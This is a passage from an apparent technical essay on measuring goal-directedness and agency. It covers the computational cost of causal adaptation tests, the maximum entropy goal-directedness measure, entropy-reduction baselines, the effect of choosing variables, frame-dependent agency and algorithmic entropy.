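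The maximum number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of variables. A chain of four binary variables takes up to 41,728 comparisons, a chain of five up to 540,672, and a chain of ten up to about 76 billion. Extra arrows also increase the number. For the mouse that sees the cheese before it moves, success depends on both the cheese's position and the mouse's move, so there are 16 possible rules for success. That graph still has only three ordinary variables, but it can take up to 24,160 comparisons.

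Kenton and colleagues note that faster search methods exist, though they usually require more assumptions. For example, an investigator may already know that the ice and the cheese don't adapt to anything, and want to know only what the mouse's policy responds to. This requires 16 worlds, one for each combination of a rule for the ice and a rule for the cheese. The mouse must learn a policy in each world, which for a frozen network means 16 training runs.

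These figures also don't account for chance. If the floor is slippery only some of the time, each comparison takes many trials. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 45% one takes about 400 trials at each setting.

### Planning again for every value of β

In the agent-or-device test, a planner runs once for each goal, because the supposed agent's error rate doesn't affect which moves are best. In MEG, however, changing the rationality parameter β can change the predicted route, because a system that is likely to make mistakes later should avoid places where mistakes have worse consequences.

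Suppose a system chooses between two routes. The short one ends beside a cliff, where one move is worth +10 and the other −10. The long one ends in a meadow, where both moves are worth +8. MEG values each route at (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu), where u is the utility of each final move. At β = 1, the short route is worth 10.0 and the long one 8.7, so the predicted system takes the short route 79% of the time. At β = 0.1, the values are 11.3 and 14.9, and it takes the short route only 41% of the time. (The values can exceed the utilities because the formula gives credit for randomness.)

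Each time the algorithm changes β, it must therefore work backwards from the last decision again and find the new policy's average utility. In a grid of 40 squares, with four moves and 20 time steps, each pass calculates 40 × 4 × 20 = 3,200 values. A world described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a pass with the same moves and time steps would calculate about 86 billion. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm must also repeat the pass whenever it adjusts the utility function.

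### Searching over every start

The blind baseline covers every starting distribution. There are infinitely many of these, but the search is easier than it sounds.

If actions have deterministic effects, the investigator only has to count how many starting states each action sends to the same final state. An action that sends k starting states to one final state destroys log₂ k bits when those k states are equally likely and no others occur. The baseline is log₂ of the largest such k for any action, which is 1 bit for the string game and log₂ 5 bits for the faulty computer service.

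If actions have random effects, the investigator has to search the distributions for each action. The quantity to maximise is

H(X) − H(Y) = H(X|Y) − H(Y|X).

Mixing two starting distributions gives a reduction at least as large as the average of their separate reductions. Any local maximum is therefore also a global maximum, so a program that keeps making small improvements will approach the true maximum.

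The main difficulty is the number of states and actions. The five-bit game has 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of string and guess, but a 100-bit version has about 10⁶⁰, far too many to list. The investigator then has to reason from the rules. This is easy in the game, because a fixed guess merges at most two strings however long they are, but nobody has such simple rules for a robot in a factory.

A record of the system's actions can help, because the proof of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem applies the baseline only to actions the system takes, so the investigator can leave out the others. For the perfect cheese-follower that could sit still but never does, leaving out sitting still raises the certified information from zero to 1 bit. But leaving out an action the system does take could produce a false proof.

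### Too many states to sample

The investigator must also estimate the entropies from a limited number of trials. The simplest method treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With n trials, its estimate cannot exceed log₂ n bits, however uncertain the state is.

Suppose an experimenter sets 20 switches by coin toss, so their entropy is known to be 20 bits, and a system then leaves them alone. The final entropy is also 20 bits, but an estimate from 1,000 trials can't exceed 9.97, so the system appears to have removed at least 10 bits. If the system can only leave the switches alone or flip a fixed set of them, none of its actions turns two different states into the same one, and the baseline is zero. The investigator will then wrongly credit the system with using at least 10 bits of information about the switches.

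Estimating both entropies from 1,000 trials removes this false positive but can hide real effects. If a system reduces the entropy from 20 bits to 12, the estimates will be about 9.97 and 9.73 bits, so an 8-bit fall will look like a fall of about a quarter of a bit. An investigator can use fewer trials by grouping similar states, but the grouping can change the result.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

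Suppose a robot starts in one of eight numbered parking bays, each equally likely. It can drive to any bay, but tosses a coin to choose between bay 3 and bay 6. The table shows its entropy reduction and MEG, in bits, when the investigator groups the bays in different ways and uses the groups as MEG's target.

| Grouping | Entropy before | Entropy after | Reduction | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate bays | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
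| Bays 1–4 and bays 5–8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bays 3 and 6, and the rest | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | 2 |
| Bay 3, and the rest | 0.544 | 1 | −0.456 | 0.596 |

The robot does the same thing in every row. An investigator who recorded only which half of the car park the robot ended up in would find no sign of a goal. The certified information is zero throughout, because a blind robot could do at least as well by always driving to the same bay.

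MEG also depends on how finely the investigator divides the system's actions. A perfect cheese-follower scores 1 bit if its options are left and right. If the investigator divides steps to the right into slow, medium and fast but keeps left as one option, the score rises to 1.21 bits. Dividing steps to the left in the same way brings it back to 1 bit.

For the adaptation test, the choice of variables affects which of them look like decisions or utilities. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. Three people model this with different variables:

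| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the last row, the thermometer looks like an end in itself because the model leaves out what the thermometer is for. Kenton and colleagues don't regard the three results as contradictory. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is the kind of thermometer that gets built, which does respond to a change in the temperature scale.

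They also advise choosing variables that the investigator knows how to measure and change. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and a value of one variable should never logically rule out a value of another. Many different sets of variables would meet these conditions.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that choices like these are unavoidable. It starts from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that an observer can't check for any of these properties without first making an arbitrary choice:

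- **Boundary.** When a person uses a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. Telling such cases apart requires a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables the model includes.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
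- **Adaptation.** A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive in that its output varies with its input, and fixed in that the rule never changes.

The paper calls the four choices together a *reference frame* and concludes that any measurement of agency is relative to one. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to future work.

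The argument gives good reason to think that a claim about agency is incomplete until somebody states these choices, but less reason to think that the choices are arbitrary. The fixed cheese-follower responds to the position of the cheese but doesn't respond when somebody reverses its steps. Both facts hold in any frame, and "is it adaptive?" seems to have two answers only because the question leaves out what the system is supposed to adapt to. Similarly, a thermostat alone is a different system from a thermostat plus its designers, so different verdicts on the two don't conflict. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* anticipates this objection about boundaries and replies that its case also rests on the other three properties.

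The point about goals is harder to answer, since any behaviour fits some goal. But some goals predict behaviour much better than others. Indifference between all outcomes, for example, fits every record but predicts nothing. The paper suggests that observers could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, but it leaves open which principles for choosing are defensible. If predictive power is a good principle, the choice is not arbitrary, although several frames may predict equally well.

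Nobody has provided rules for converting a measurement of agency from one frame to another. Physicists have such rules for speed, which is also measured relative to a frame, and some physical quantities are the same in every frame. The closest result for agency is the theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues, which implies that, under certain conditions, simplifying the description of a rock can't turn it into a non-trivial agent.

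One condition is that the simplified description keep different inputs distinct. Suppose a doorman always admits adults and never admits children. If the description records only that "a person" arrives, the doorman will seem to become stricter when a school opens nearby, although his rule hasn't changed. Jørgensen and colleagues call their theorem a first example and hope for a more complete theory of when agency does and doesn't emerge.

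*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to approaches based on the intentional stance because the interpretation of agency may vary with the level of agency that the observer assumes. It argues instead for *agent determinism*, which tries to explain how an agent initiates its own actions. However, it also divides agency into levels and accepts that researchers may disagree about which levels count as agency, so the observer still has to choose.

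### Entropy without an observer's probabilities

Another response is to make the measurements less dependent on the observer. Shannon entropy depends on an observer's beliefs. Daniel C argues that entropy should be objective, because the free space in the memory of Maxwell's demon shouldn't depend on what anyone else believes about it.

*Algorithmic entropy* instead assigns a number to each state. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use a definition by Péter Gács:

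S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x).

Here x is a group of similar physical states, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that identifies the group, and π(x) is the group's size. If all groups are the same size, their algorithmic entropies differ only through K(x). A thousand switches that are all on have low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print "on" a thousand times. Most random settings of the switches have an algorithmic entropy of about 1,000 bits.

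Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The robot can then do either a full charge's worth of work or none. Algorithmic entropy gives the right answer in each case, while a calculation with Shannon entropy gives about half a charge's worth.

The investigator still has to group the states. In classical physics, the information in an exact microscopic state stays constant, so a measure that used exact states would not show entropy rising. Ebtekar and Hutter require a grouping in which the system's future depends only on its present group, not on earlier ones. This condition gives a physical reason to reject some groupings, which most choices of frame lack. Which groupings satisfy it, even approximately, is an open problem.

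The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the standard result that, for any two general-purpose computers, these lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. But the constant can be very large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a random string of a million bits, which on an ordinary computer almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Müller then defines a computer that prints this string when its input is 0 and treats any input beginning with 1 as an ordinary program, so the string's shortest program on that computer is one bit long.

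Müller tried to exclude such contrived computers by imagining a random walk in which computers emulate one another. Contrived computers are hard to emulate, so the walk should rarely visit them. But Müller proved that over the set of all computers, the walk never settles into stable proportions. Müller argues that every other attempt will also leave some ambiguity, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of computer an outstanding problem. It shows that choosing a computer is equivalent to choosing an encoding, and suggests that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a computer is.

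Ebtekar and Hutter consider the problem negligible for large physical systems. Even if translating between two computers took a 12-gibibyte program, far larger than any practical interpreter they know of, the computers would disagree by at most 103 billion bits. That is less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, while a glass of water has an entropy of about 1,000 joules per kelvin. They also argue that a realistic computer has a microscopic control unit, with no room for a long string like Müller's, but they have not yet made this argument rigorous.

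This defence doesn't help with the small systems on which researchers have mostly tried tests for goal-directedness. The string game involves five bits, while even a one-kilobyte interpreter is 8,000 bits long, so a change of computer could easily reverse the order of any two five-bit strings.

Algorithmic entropy is also *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can calculate it for every state. Finding a short program that outputs a state proves that the state's entropy is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is high. An investigator who compresses a system's starting and final states therefore can't be sure that entropy fell. The starting state might be the output of a short program that nobody has recognised, just as the digits of π look random to someone who doesn't know them.

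Ebtekar and Hutter argue that entropy has to be uncomputable in this way. Suppose a program could prove that particular states had high entropy under some rival measure. A short program could then search for such a state and print it. It could also erase an existing copy of that state by generating a second copy and using it to undo the first. The rival measure would then fall sharply with nothing to compensate, so it couldn't obey the second law of thermodynamics.

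In practice, an investigator can get round the problem by setting the starting state at random. If 1,000 switches are set by coin toss, the chance that some program of 980 bits or fewer describes the result is less than one in a million. But this method relies on a probability distribution, which algorithmic entropy was meant to avoid.

Tests based on algorithmic entropy also need a candidate goal. Suppose a locksmith resets a lock with 1,000 binary switches to its owner's randomly chosen combination. The switches go from one random arrangement to another, so their algorithmic entropy hardly changes. The entropy of the final arrangement falls to almost zero if the program that generates it receives the owner's combination as input, but an investigator would think to supply the combination only if they already suspected what the locksmith was trying to do.
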